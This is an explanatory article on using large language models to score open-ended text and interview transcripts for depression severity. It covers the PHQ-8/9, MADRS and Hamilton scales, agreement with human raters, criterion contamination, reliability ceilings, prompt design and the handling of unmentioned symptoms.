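# Large language models as raters of open-ended psychological text: prompting, repeatability and agreement with human raters

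## What it means for a language model to rate a text

A researcher or clinician rates a psychological text with a large language model by giving the model something a person wrote or said, along with scoring instructions, and treating the resulting number as a measure of some quality of that person, most often the severity of depression. Psychologists call the quality being measured the construct, and the written rules that tie evidence to scores the rubric. Trained people scored interviews against rubrics for decades before computers could help. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues, does the same job in seconds, and anyone who can type out instructions can set it up to do so.

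### Open-ended text and why people want to score it

Open-ended text is any text in which people choose their own words instead of ticking a box. Some of it is written in answer to a researcher's question, such as the essays and sentence completions from high-school students in China that Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) used in *Augmenting Rating-Scale Measures with Text-Derived Items*. They also mention therapy transcripts, reflective journals and voice diaries, which clinical psychologists now record in quantity. Other examples are typed conversations with crisis lines and the transcripts of psychiatric interviews used in much depression research. Clinical notes differ somewhat because the words are the clinician's, so a model that scores a note is rating someone else's summary of the patient.

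One reason to score free text, even though a questionnaire takes less work, is that fixed answers leave things out. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people described the hardest part of depression to live with. Mental pain came up most often, yet neither the standard diagnostic criteria nor the common scales include it. The paper also cites an estimate that free answers carry 4.8 times as much information as rating scales, though a good deal of what people write about their lives has no bearing on how depressed they are. Watson and colleagues tested the benefit more directly by adding model-scored text to a 19-item depression questionnaire. At best, the text improved precision about as much as six more questions would have.

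*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes language produced during a clinical assessment from language people produce in everyday life, such as posts or text messages. An assessment usually also produces a rating or questionnaire score, which a model's estimate would mostly duplicate. An estimate from everyday text would add more, but it is harder to check because such text usually lacks a criterion, an outside measure such as a clinician's rating to compare with the model's score. Much of the evidence therefore comes from clinical assessments, where model scores are least needed, and it may not carry over to diaries or chats.

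### The depression scales

Patients fill in the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) by marking how often each of nine symptoms occurred in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The item scores add up to a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians can remember those numbers. The PHQ-8 omits the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its total runs from 0 to 24. Researchers who have only remote contact with their participants tend to prefer it, presumably because nobody is on hand to respond to a worrying answer. According to the trial report *Digitally managing depression*, the omission has little effect on the scale because people endorse that item less often than any other. The usual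 threshold for a positive screen is 10 on both versions.

The PHQ measures how often symptoms occur. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, a study in southwestern Madagascar, asked for the number of days out of fourteen and counted two to six as "several days" and seven to eleven as "more than half the days". The sentence "I can't sleep" doesn't give a number of days, so a human or model rater has to guess it to score the sentence on the PHQ.

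Clinicians or trained interviewers score the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). In *A New Depression Scale Designed to be Sensitive to Change*, Montgomery and Åsberg (1979) started with a 65-item inventory and kept the ten items that changed most, and tracked overall change best, in 64 patients taking antidepressants. Each item is scored from 0 to 6, for a total of 0 to 60. Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025), who tested language models on this scale in *LLAMADRS*, explain that only the even scores have written descriptions, and an odd score means a rating between the two adjacent descriptions. Totals of 7 to 19 count as mild, 20 to 34 as moderate, and 35 or more as severe.

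The Hamilton scale (HAM-D), which dates from 1960, is also scored by a clinician. The 17-item form, in the copy titled *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2011), has nine items scored from 0 to 4 and eight scored from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 52. A total of 7 or less is in the normal range. Several of its anchors, the descriptions attached to particular scores, depend on what the clinician observes. A patient scores 3 for depressed mood if it shows in their face, posture, voice and tendency to weep, and the agitation item is scored from signs such as fidgeting and hand-wringing. A transcript omits nearly all of this. In the weight-loss item, 3 means "not assessed", so a program that simply adds up the scores would count missing information as three points of depression.

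On the severity part of the Clinical Global Impressions scale (CGI-S), the clinician gives a single rating of how ill the patient is now, from 1 (normal) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). The rating covers the past seven days and can be used for any psychiatric disorder. Busner and Targum (2007), in *The Clinical Global Impressions Scale*, note that there are no universally accepted guidelines for scoring the seven points. The clinician relies on experience with similar patients and uses all available information, including chart notes and relatives' reports. A model that produces a CGI-S score from one transcript has much less evidence.

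### How a model produces a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which splits into "pic" and "nic". The rating instructions and the patient's text go in together as one string of tokens. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "I wrote a", an example from *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), "letter" and "book" should get high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. The program picks one token, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

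The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make the words that actually came next more probable. The weights stay fixed once people start to use the model, so it does not learn from one patient to the next. An earlier patient's text can still influence a later score if both are in the same conversation.

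*Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a custom version of ChatGPT to question people about their mood and turn their free answers into scores on a short form of the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire. Its self-blame item runs from 0, "I do not blame myself", to 3, "I blame myself for anything bad that happens". Suppose a woman writes that she keeps going over her mistakes at work, and the prompt asks the model for one digit. The model might assign a probability of 0.10 to the token "0", 0.45 to "1", 0.35 to "2" and 0.10 to "3" (the figures are invented). Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives a 1. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities gives a 2 about one time in three, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Averaging the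 four digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives 1.45. Each of these scores is a defensible reading of the same model's output for the same text.

The digit a model gives as a rating is a token like any other, and its probability depends on everything that precedes it and on patterns in the training text. McCoy and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on counting and found that it did worse when the correct answer was a number that rarely appears in print, such as 29, than when it was a common one, such as 30. Current models count much better, but they still produce ratings through next-token probabilities, so the order or labelling of the answer options can shift a score. Conde and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation that produced it. A written justification is still useful because a person can compare it with the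 text.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, observes that "a model becomes a rater only through choices". Someone has to choose the model, the prompt wording, the answer format, how much of the conversation to supply, the settings and how to convert the output into a score. Together, these choices are the rater configuration. Lin combined eleven models with a handful of the other choices and produced 880 different raters, so a model's name alone does not identify the rater.

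Computers scored text long before large language models existed. Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page described in 1966, graded essays on surface features such as word length and sentence complexity. A similar method in psychology counts words like "sad" or "hopeless". Counting is transparent and gives the same result every time, but it adds a point for hopelessness when someone writes "I'm not hopeless any more".

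Researchers later began training models to predict people's questionnaire scores from the words in their texts. Gu and colleagues did this with 963 people. The early models ignored word order. Gu and colleagues report that when researchers re-analysed one set of written answers with a model that takes order and context into account, the correlations with questionnaire scores rose from .19–.49 to .61–.74.

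Prompting a general-purpose model requires no labelled texts (zero-shot prompting) or only a few worked examples in the instructions (few-shot prompting). A model fitted to several hundred real PHQ scores tends to be about right on average for similar people, because fitting brings its average prediction close to the average of those scores. A prompted model has not been adjusted in this way, so its scores may be consistently too high or too low.

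### Repeatability, agreement and validity

For a language model, repeatability is how closely the same configuration reproduces its own score on the same text. Agreement is how closely two different raters, human or model, score the same text. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly repeatable, because it shows the same person the same figure every time. It differs from an accurate scale by three kilos for everybody, although both would rank a family from lightest to heaviest in the same order. Two scales with the same fault would agree exactly even though both are wrong.

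A score is valid if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high, its owner can correct this offset by subtracting three kilos from each reading. But if the owner uses the readings as a measure of fitness, the correction will not make them valid, because weight is the wrong quantity.

Both faults occur in text ratings. Lin writes that a rater "behaves like a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero". On the PHQ-8, a model that adds three points turns a person's 8 into an 11, which is above the threshold of 10, and it can do so identically on every run. The fitness problem is harder to see. Lin's raters flagged talkative people more often than those people's questionnaire scores predicted, so the ratings may partly reflect how much a person talks, though this does not prove it. Human ratings are not a safe standard for comparison either.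 In a 1971 study that Lin mentions, American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews.

One standard measure of a model's error is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between the model's score and the criterion, in scale points. MAE does not distinguish constant errors from inconsistent ones. A bathroom scale that is always off by three kilos in the same direction has an MAE of three kilos, and so does one that reads three kilos too high half the time and three too low the other half. The length of the rating scale also matters, since an error of 4 points is a sixth of the PHQ-8's range but only a fifteenth of the MADRS's.

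The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people rated. The rest comes from differences between raters or from noise, so an ICC close to 1 means the score depends almost entirely on who was rated.

Kappa measures agreement on categories, such as a positive or negative screen, and corrects for agreement by chance. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the chatbot and PHQ-9 results matched for 76.5% of 115 people. Most of these people had no depression, and two raters who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance, in this case about 59% of the time, as calculated from the published figures. The kappa was 0.43, meaning that the observed agreement was 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

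No single coefficient measures validity. Researchers usually compare scores with a criterion, such as the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, but the criterion also has errors. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 patients without seeing their PHQ-9 forms. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 41 patients, of whom 36 had scored 10 or more and five had not. Another 33 patients scored 10 or more, although the interviewers found no depressive disorder. A model that reproduced every PHQ-9 score would reproduce those errors too. Kroenke and colleagues checked repeatability separately, by comparing the form with the same questions asked by telephone within 48 hours. The two totals correlated at 0.84, with averages of 5.08 and 5.03. This was not a pure repeat, because on the telephone an interviewer asked the questions and graded the answers.

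## Choosing the text and the human ratings to compare with

Before writing a prompt, a researcher has to choose the text the model will rate and the human ratings that will serve as the criterion. A careless pairing can make a model look much better than it is. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) showed this in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, a study of 110 volunteers at a university. Graduate students in clinical psychology interviewed each volunteer twice in one sitting. The first interview was a life history, with broad questions about education, relationships, sleep, health and the future. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions on the diagnostic criteria for major depression, and the number of criteria met was the criterion score.

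GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, then judged the same ten criteria from each transcript. Its totals correlated with the interviewers' totals at 0.90 when it read the diagnostic interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history. But the volunteers had also filled in the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and the model's totals from the two transcripts correlated with those scores about equally, at 0.53 and 0.55.

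The advantage disappeared because the diagnostic interview had supplied both the text and the criterion. When someone answers yes to a question about fatigue, the interviewer records a symptom, and a model that reads the same answer records it too. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. A correlation of 0.90 under these conditions is good evidence that the model could act as a second rater of that interview, but weak evidence that it would detect depression in a therapy session or a diary. Testing that requires text from therapy sessions or diaries, and a criterion collected separately.

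### The question, the time window and the length

Raters can only score what a question leads people to mention. Gu and colleagues asked for written answers to the question "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" The instructions asked people to write more about their answer, whether or not they had been depressed. If only depressed people had been asked to write more, many healthy people would presumably have written "no" and left a rater almost nothing to score.

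The two weeks in the question match the period the PHQ-9 covers. Other measures cover different periods, such as one week for the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire in the same study. Li and colleagues told their models to count only evidence from the past two weeks, but a life history covers decades, and people telling one don't always date their symptoms. The interviewers had recorded only about 37% of the symptoms that GPT-4 Turbo marked as present from the life histories. Some of the rest may have been real symptoms from earlier years.

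A clinical interview of half an hour or more contains more evidence than a paragraph on one topic written in a minute or two, but also more material unrelated to a given symptom. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model divide 40-minute interviews from depression drug trials into ten parts, one for each MADRS item, before scoring them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 scored 0.98 against human sorting of the utterances, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62. The interviewers had followed a script, which made the sorting easier than it would be with ordinary conversation.

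For spoken material, the choice of text also includes the choice of transcript. When Lin replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones, screening decisions changed for 5% of people under the median rater configuration and for 37% under the most affected one.

### Single words or a full paragraph

Gu and colleagues compared four ways of answering the same question: choosing five words from a list, writing five words, writing five short phrases, or writing at least a paragraph. Each person answered in all four ways about depression and again about worry, then filled in the PHQ-9, the CES-D, the GAD-7 (a seven-item anxiety questionnaire) and a worry questionnaire. The list contained the 31 words that people in earlier research had used most often to describe their depression or worry, including "blue", "lonely" and "hopeful".

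The language model RoBERTa-large turned each answer into a list of numbers, and regression models fitted to data from 963 people converted those numbers into predicted questionnaire scores. The researchers then froze the fitted models and publicly registered them, along with a prediction that each model's scores would correlate above 0.50 with those from its questionnaire. They tested the models on 145 new people, recruited 41 months after the first group, and the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. The table gives the main results for the new people.

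| Response format | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Correlation with GAD-7 | Depression score, correlation with itself two weeks later | Depression score, correlation with mental health visits in the past year | Median time for both topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose words from a list | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 55 s |
| Write words | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 120 s |
| Write phrases | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 133 s |
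| Write a paragraph | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 180 s |
| PHQ-9 itself (time includes GAD-7) | – | – | 0.85 | 0.35 | 66 s |

The word list matched the questionnaires about as well as anything else and took less time than filling them in. The match is not very surprising, since ticking "lonely" on a list is close to answering a questionnaire. The paragraph took three times as long and matched the questionnaires slightly less well, but it tended to correlate best with sick leave and healthcare visits. Gu and colleagues report that scores from the paragraph did as well as or better than the questionnaires on these outcomes in 9 of 12 comparisons. However, six of those nine compared a score from writing about depression with an anxiety or worry questionnaire. Against the two depression questionnaires, the paragraph scores did as well or better in only three of six comparisons. The sample was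 145 people, most of whom had taken no sick leave, so differences of a few hundredths in correlation mean little.

All four formats were less stable over two weeks than the PHQ-9. Gu and colleagues suggest that free text may pick up real changes that questionnaires miss. The simpler explanation is that people write different things on different days, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

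When the models used all eight answers to predict both PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, the predictions correlated at 0.93, higher than the 0.82 correlation between the questionnaire scores. When the models predicted each score using only the answer to the question about depression or anxiety, respectively, the correlation fell to between 0.51 and 0.65. Separate questions are therefore better for researchers who want separate scores for depression and anxiety.

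Two features of the design limit what the study can show about prompted models. Gu and colleagues fitted their models to questionnaire scores instead of prompting them, so the study is better evidence of how much information each format contains than of how well a prompted rater would use it. All participants wrote freely before filling in the questionnaires, and having just described themselves as depressed could affect which boxes they ticked. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* randomised the order, so that any such effect would not always run in the same direction.

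### What a transcript leaves out

The first MADRS item, apparent sadness, depends on how the patient looks and sounds, which a transcript can't convey. Kebe and colleagues found it among the hardest items for nearly all of their 25 models. The model with the lowest average error per item, Qwen 2.5 72B, was off by 0.94 points on apparent sadness and by 0.50 on reduced appetite, even though the interviewers had asked patients what other people said about how they looked.

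Symptoms that nobody asked about are a different problem, because the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing. A patient who never mentions appetite may be eating normally or may not have thought to bring it up. Li and colleagues instructed their models to answer "no" when they found no evidence, which counts unmentioned symptoms as absent. That is reasonable after a structured interview. Fodor and colleagues used trial interviews that followed SIGMA, a guide with scripted questions and follow-ups for every MADRS item, so few topics went unmentioned. In a diary, unmentioned topics are normal, and a low total may only mean that the writer wrote about other things.

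### Self-report, one clinician or several

Self-report questionnaires are the cheapest criterion, and they can test whether a model recovers how people describe themselves. They can't show whether a clinician would agree. In Li and colleagues' sample, the PHQ-9 and the diagnostic interview correlated at only 0.58, although they ask about nearly the same symptoms. Questionnaire scores also aren't very specific. Lin found that PHQ-8 scores correlated at 0.84 with scores for post-traumatic stress in the same people, so a model could match the PHQ-8 well by picking up general distress.

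A clinician's rating reflects training, follow-up questions and observation, but also one person's habits. Kebe and colleagues used a collection of 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients, in which a single trained research assistant scored each session. If a model differs from that assistant by one point on an item, nobody can tell from the collection whether a second assistant would have differed by as much.

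Two or more independent ratings of each text make it possible to check the human scoring. In Fodor and colleagues' study, a rater at the clinic scored each of 1,602 trial interviews, and a reviewer scored it again from the audio recording. The clinic raters were trained, but reviewers judged their scoring problematic in 60 of the 610 interviews that they labelled for quality. The researchers used the reviewers' scores as the criterion. The reviewers had heard the patients' voices and the models had not, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

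When several clinicians rate the same person, researchers can average the scores or ask the clinicians to discuss them and agree on one, which is called a consensus rating. Either method reduces the influence of any one clinician's habits. However, the most confident clinician can decide the consensus score, and afterwards the agreement looks perfect. Only the scores from before the discussion show how much the clinicians differed, so they are worth keeping.

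### DAIC-WOZ, the interviews that many studies share

Clinical interviews are hard to obtain, so many studies use the same ones. Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced one widely used collection in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*, which had over a thousand citations by 2024. The corpus includes 189 interviews known as DAIC-WOZ, short for "Wizard of Oz", in which participants talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen, while a person in another room controlled what Ellie said. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) describes 191 fixed prompts, including questions about sleep and short responses such as "uh huh" and "that's great". Sessions lasted from 7 to 33 minutes, according to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

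The criterion in DAIC-WOZ is the participant's own PHQ-8 score, so a study on this dataset measures agreement with self-report and can't show agreement with a clinician, even if the paper is presented as detecting depression. About 30% of participants reached the screening threshold.

The corpus is divided into 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. If 30% of the test group is above the threshold, that is about 14 people, so a model that misses one more of them loses seven percentage points of sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds). Small differences between published results on these 47 interviews are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The public files lack individual symptom scores for the test group, as *Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech* (2024) notes, so researchers who study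 single symptoms have to test on other parts of the corpus.

Researchers must also choose whether the model reads Ellie's lines. The hidden operator picked follow-up questions after hearing the participant, so the questions contain hints about the answers. When Lin gave models only Ellie's lines, the median model still ranked people slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.50 is chance). Lin also used 86 interviews from a later extension of the corpus, in which a computer program ran Ellie without an operator and software made the transcripts. The two sets differ enough that good results on one may not carry over to the other.

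### Why human ratings set a ceiling

Errors in the criterion limit how well even a perfect model can correlate with it. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the limit in 1904. Call a score's reliability the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's scores × reliability of the criterion)

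If the clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and the model's scores have a reliability of 0.90, a model that measured exactly the same thing as the clinicians would still correlate with them at only about 0.85. This maximum is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and psychologists call the loss attenuation. A correlation of 0.80 would be close to the best possible result here, but would leave more room to improve if the clinicians' ratings were very reliable.

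Researchers sometimes set the upper limit on a model's correlation with a questionnaire too low. Gu and colleagues used the questionnaire's reliability as the limit. This was 0.79 for the PHQ-9, so their best model's correlation of 0.78 seemed close to the maximum. By Spearman's formula, the limit for a perfectly reliable model is the square root of 0.79, or about 0.89. Their CES-D results also suggest that their limits were too low, because the correlation was 0.83 and the supposed limit was 0.78.

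The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. In the study by Li and colleagues, the ten diagnostic questions had an internal consistency of 0.66. This measures how closely the items go together, and researchers often use it to estimate reliability. A reliability of 0.66 would put the ceiling at about 0.81, but the model that read the same interview reached 0.90. Internal consistency tends to be low for symptoms as different as appetite and guilt, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably contamination. If a volunteer misunderstood a question, the interviewer and the model both scored the misunderstanding, and their shared error counted as agreement.

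One way to raise the ceiling is to average several raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If three raters each have a reliability of 0.60, their average rating has a reliability of 1.8 divided by 2.2, or about 0.82. Two raters would give 0.75 and five would give 0.88, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. Using three raters instead of one raises the highest correlation a perfectly reliable model could reach from 0.77 to 0.90. The calculation works only if the raters' errors are random and tend to cancel out.

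### How closely experts agree

Experts can agree very well on depression severity when they use a structured interview. Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, had five experienced raters interview the same four simulated patients, which a language model voiced from scripted symptom profiles. The ICC was 0.90 for the MADRS total. Single-item ICCs ranged from 0.63 for inner tension to 0.98 for lassitude (difficulty getting started on things), with concentration difficulties at 0.69. An earlier study of the SIGMA guide with real patients found an ICC of 0.93 for the total.

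With only four patients, the ICC of 0.90 was imprecise, and its plausible values ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The patients' intended totals also ranged from 15 (mild) to 39 (severe). The same five raters would have had a lower ICC if all four patients had been moderately depressed, because the patients would have differed less. Although the raters agreed with each other, their totals were off from the intended scores by 5.8 points on average, mostly too high. Either the raters were too severe or the simulated patients sounded sicker than their profiles, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

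*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower agreement, with ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295. Three psychiatrists read 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems and rated each reply on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm. They weren't rating anyone's symptoms, so these figures don't estimate how well psychiatrists agree about depression.

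The study is still useful because it shows how a rubric can fall short. The psychiatrists had a written rubric and a 90-minute session to practise with it, yet they disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this quality and explained in an interview that, for a good score, the chatbot had to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help. More practice might not have changed either view, because the rubric did not settle the question they disagreed on.

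Averaging raised the pooled ICC from 0.269 for one psychiatrist to 0.525 for three, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take eleven psychiatrists to reach 0.80. But when two psychiatrists give a 4 and a 2 because they apply different standards, the average is a 3 that neither believes, and making the average more reliable doesn't resolve their disagreement. Clinicians using a depression rubric might similarly disagree about whether tiredness from caring for a newborn counts as a symptom, and it is better to settle that in the rubric before anyone starts rating.

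### Training, blinding and the number of raters

For the inpatient interviews that Kebe and colleagues used, each research assistant had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on every item with separate practice material before rating alone. This test shows that raters agreed at the start, but Bossio-Botero and colleagues point out that scores often shift during a trial, and that common training methods such as role-play with colleagues do little to improve ratings. It makes sense to repeat the test during a long study.

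Raters should also be blind to anything that could pull their scores towards the result the researchers hope for, including the model's score, the other raters' scores, the patient's questionnaire and whether the interview took place before or after treatment. In the simulated-patient study, after the raters had submitted their scores, the researchers showed them the intended ones and asked whether each patient's behaviour had matched its profile. The raters said yes for all 20 interviews, including those where their own scores were far from the intended ones. The behaviour may have fit both sets of scores, but people easily accept an answer they have just seen.

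If it isn't practical for several people to rate every text, two people can independently rate a random portion of the texts. This is enough to estimate how reliable one rater is, and the formulas above then give the ceiling and how much a second or third rater would add.

### Privacy

The strongest models usually run on a company's servers, so using one means sending patients' words outside the clinic. Before giving transcripts to the models, Li and colleagues used software to remove the names of people, organisations and places, then removed a further list of local terms. Such redaction is imperfect because a life story can identify someone even without names. Kebe and colleagues ran open models on the original, identifiable transcripts with an ethics board's approval. Outside researchers can get only a version of those transcripts without identifying details, after signing an agreement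 on its use.

Fodor and colleagues worked mainly from transcripts, partly because a voice or a face can identify a patient, and so they lost the tone and expression that the first MADRS item depends on. Their contracts also prevent them from releasing the interviews or the trained models, so outside researchers cannot check the scores against the same patients. DAIC-WOZ is easier to share, which is partly why it is popular. *AVEC 2016* (2016), which describes a research competition that used the corpus, lists it as free for research. But the *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* forbids publishing anything that identifies a participant, and a researcher who wants to paste the transcripts into an online chatbot should check the terms first.

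## Writing the prompt and turning answers into a score

Kebe and colleagues' prompt for the MADRS, the ten-item scale that clinicians score, is a good example because it contains most of what a rating prompt needs. It covers one symptom at a time. For reduced sleep, the model receives a description of the task, a definition of the symptom, the meaning of the scores, examples, the interview text, and a request for a score with an explanation.

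The scale itself provides much of the scoring guidance. Montgomery and Åsberg defined reduced sleep as sleeping less, or less deeply, than the person normally does when well, so a patient who has always slept five hours scores 0. A score of 2 means slightly light or fitful sleep, 4 means at least two hours lost, and 6 means less than two or three hours of sleep in all.

Kebe and colleagues tested 25 open, downloadable models on the inpatient interviews described earlier. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to about 400 billion weights, and the stronger ones' ratings differed from the research assistant's by 0.6 to 1.2 points per item on average. The scale describes only the even scores, so a one-point difference is half the distance between two descriptions.

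### The task and the definition

The task statement determines whose judgement the model imitates. Lin asked models to fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would, or to answer as if they were the participant. When someone plays down their symptoms, a psychiatrist might give them a higher score than they would give themselves. If the criterion is a self-report questionnaire, a prompt that asks for a psychiatrist's opinion therefore asks for a different judgement from the one the questionnaire records.

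Lin put the transcript near the start of the prompt and the question about the symptom at the end. Tags mark where the transcript begins and ends, which helps to separate the patient's words from the instructions. The order saves time because all the prompts about one person begin with the same text, so the computer can process the transcript once and reuse the result for every symptom.

A prompt should define the construct as carefully as the task, because "depression" and "distress" can each mean several things. Watson and colleagues wrote four short prompts to score a student's text for depression from 1 to 5. Depending on the prompt, the model had to judge how likely the student was to be depressed compared with a typical peer, how much concern the text warranted, whether the writing suggested depression, or which of five descriptions best fitted the text's emotional content. The last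 of these measures the mood of the text more than the state of its author. One text was an essay about the student's saddest experience, which would be sad whether or not the student was depressed. Every prompt included the essay title, so the model could at least allow for this.

One word in the prompt can also change what is being rated. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, asked how much each participant "expresses" trouble sleeping, low energy and other symptoms. Someone who mentions insomnia once expresses less of it than someone who describes every bad night, even if they sleep equally badly.

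### The time window and the severity anchors

Lin repeated the PHQ-8's two-week window with every symptom. Lee and colleagues left it out and asked for a rating from 0, "not at all", to 10, "extremely", so symptoms from years ago could count as much as current ones. A prompt with a time window also needs a rule for undated statements. "I can't sleep" probably refers to the present, but "I went through a rough patch" could refer to any year. Without a rule, the model handles such statements case by case, and readers can't tell from the score how it treated them.

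Anchors that describe something countable are easiest to apply. Two hours of lost sleep means the same to every rater, but in one of Watson and colleagues' prompts the model has to decide where "moderate concern" becomes "high concern". When a scale leaves gaps between its anchors, as the MADRS does at the odd scores, the prompt should include instructions for using the scores in between. Otherwise a model may give only the described scores and never a 3.

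The anchors should also match those of the criterion measure. The PHQ-8 scores symptoms by how many days they occur, so a person with mild insomnia every night scores 3 on the sleep item, while a person with one terrible night scores 0 or 1. A model that rates intensity would rank these two people in the opposite order.

### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

Scored examples give the model something to compare the text with. Greene, Blair and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychiatrist Assistant*, used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about, to choose examples similar to the passage being rated. The average error per PHQ symptom, on the scale from 0 to 3, fell from 0.796 without examples to 0.619 with them. Part of the gain may have come from the scores alone, because several real 0s and 1s give the model some idea of how often low scores occur in that group.

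Examples have to come from people outside the test group, or the prompt may contain answers the model is supposed to predict. The selection also needs checking, because two people who both talk about losing a job may produce similar passages even if only one of them is depressed.

Kebe and colleagues tested their prompt without its definitions and examples. With both removed, ordinary models were off by 1.15 points per item, and models that write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer were off by 0.97. With both included, the reasoning models had no advantage. This is probably because the reasoning models reproduced parts of the MADRS from their training and worked through them, which is unnecessary when the prompt already contains the scale. Among the reasoning models, longer reasoning tended to go with smaller errors.

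Step-by-step reasoning may therefore not be worth the extra time and cost for a researcher with a well-written rubric. Writing out the rubric also lets other people read the standard and object to it, which is harder when the model supplies the standard from memory. The models in this comparison are now well behind the best available, and stronger ones may rely less on the prompt.

### Evidence quotes and the answer format

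A prompt can require the model to quote the words on which it bases a score. In the system that *EDA* (2026) describes, a separate prompt asks the model to collect evidence for each PHQ-9 symptom and forbids it to estimate a score. For every quotation, the model must give the transcript segment number and keep track of who had the symptom, when, and any negation. For example, it must attribute the symptom in "My sister couldn't get out of bed" to the sister. Ordinary frustration with a task or boredom with one activity does not automatically count as a symptom.

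*EDA* also has the model record explicit denials separately from symptoms. This distinguishes a transcript in which someone says "I'm eating fine" from one in which food never comes up. A score alone would usually not show that difference.

A simple program can check whether each quotation appears word for word in the transcript. This catches invented quotations, but someone still has to read a sample to see whether the real ones support the score. Because a model produces its answer from beginning to end, a quotation or explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. If the explanation comes afterwards, the model may write a convincing defence of a bad score.

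The simplest answer format is a single digit. Digits are safer than letters because reversing the order of the letters can change the score. Lee and colleagues asked for only the score and stopped the model after one token. This works with Llama 3.1 70B, the model they used, because it treats "10" as one token. In a model that splits numbers into separate digits, a one-token limit would cut a 10 to a 1, the opposite end of the scale, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

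### Symptoms that nobody mentioned

People rarely mention every symptom in a questionnaire, so the prompt needs a rule for those they leave out. The model can score them as absent, leave them missing, or infer them from the rest of the text. Suppose a man answers a question about his mood like this (the answer is invented):

> I wouldn't call it depression. I've felt low on maybe four days, usually after work. Nights are worse, I've been awake until three for most of them. My brother thinks I should see someone.

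The table shows scores for three PHQ-8 items based on this answer. Four days counts as "several days", which scores 1. "Most nights" counts as "more than half the days", which scores 2, though twelve or more bad nights would score 3. He doesn't mention his energy.

| Item | Unmentioned = absent | Unmentioned = missing | Unmentioned = inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trouble sleeping | 2 | 2 | 2 |
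| Little energy | 0 | – | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 from two items, or 4.5 scaled up to three | 5 |

A score of 2 for energy is a reasonable guess, since a man who works and lies awake until three is probably tired, but he didn't say so. A score of 0 is also a guess, and arguably a worse one.

The gap widens over the whole questionnaire. His answer covers only two of the eight PHQ-8 items. If unmentioned items count as absent, his total is 3. If the model infers a 2 for energy and a cautious 1 for each of the other five, the total is 10, a positive screen. Scaling up the two items he did mention gives 12, but nobody should scale up from two items, and researchers usually do so only when one or two answers are missing. For short texts like this one, the missing rule therefore gives item scores that the text supports but no usable total.

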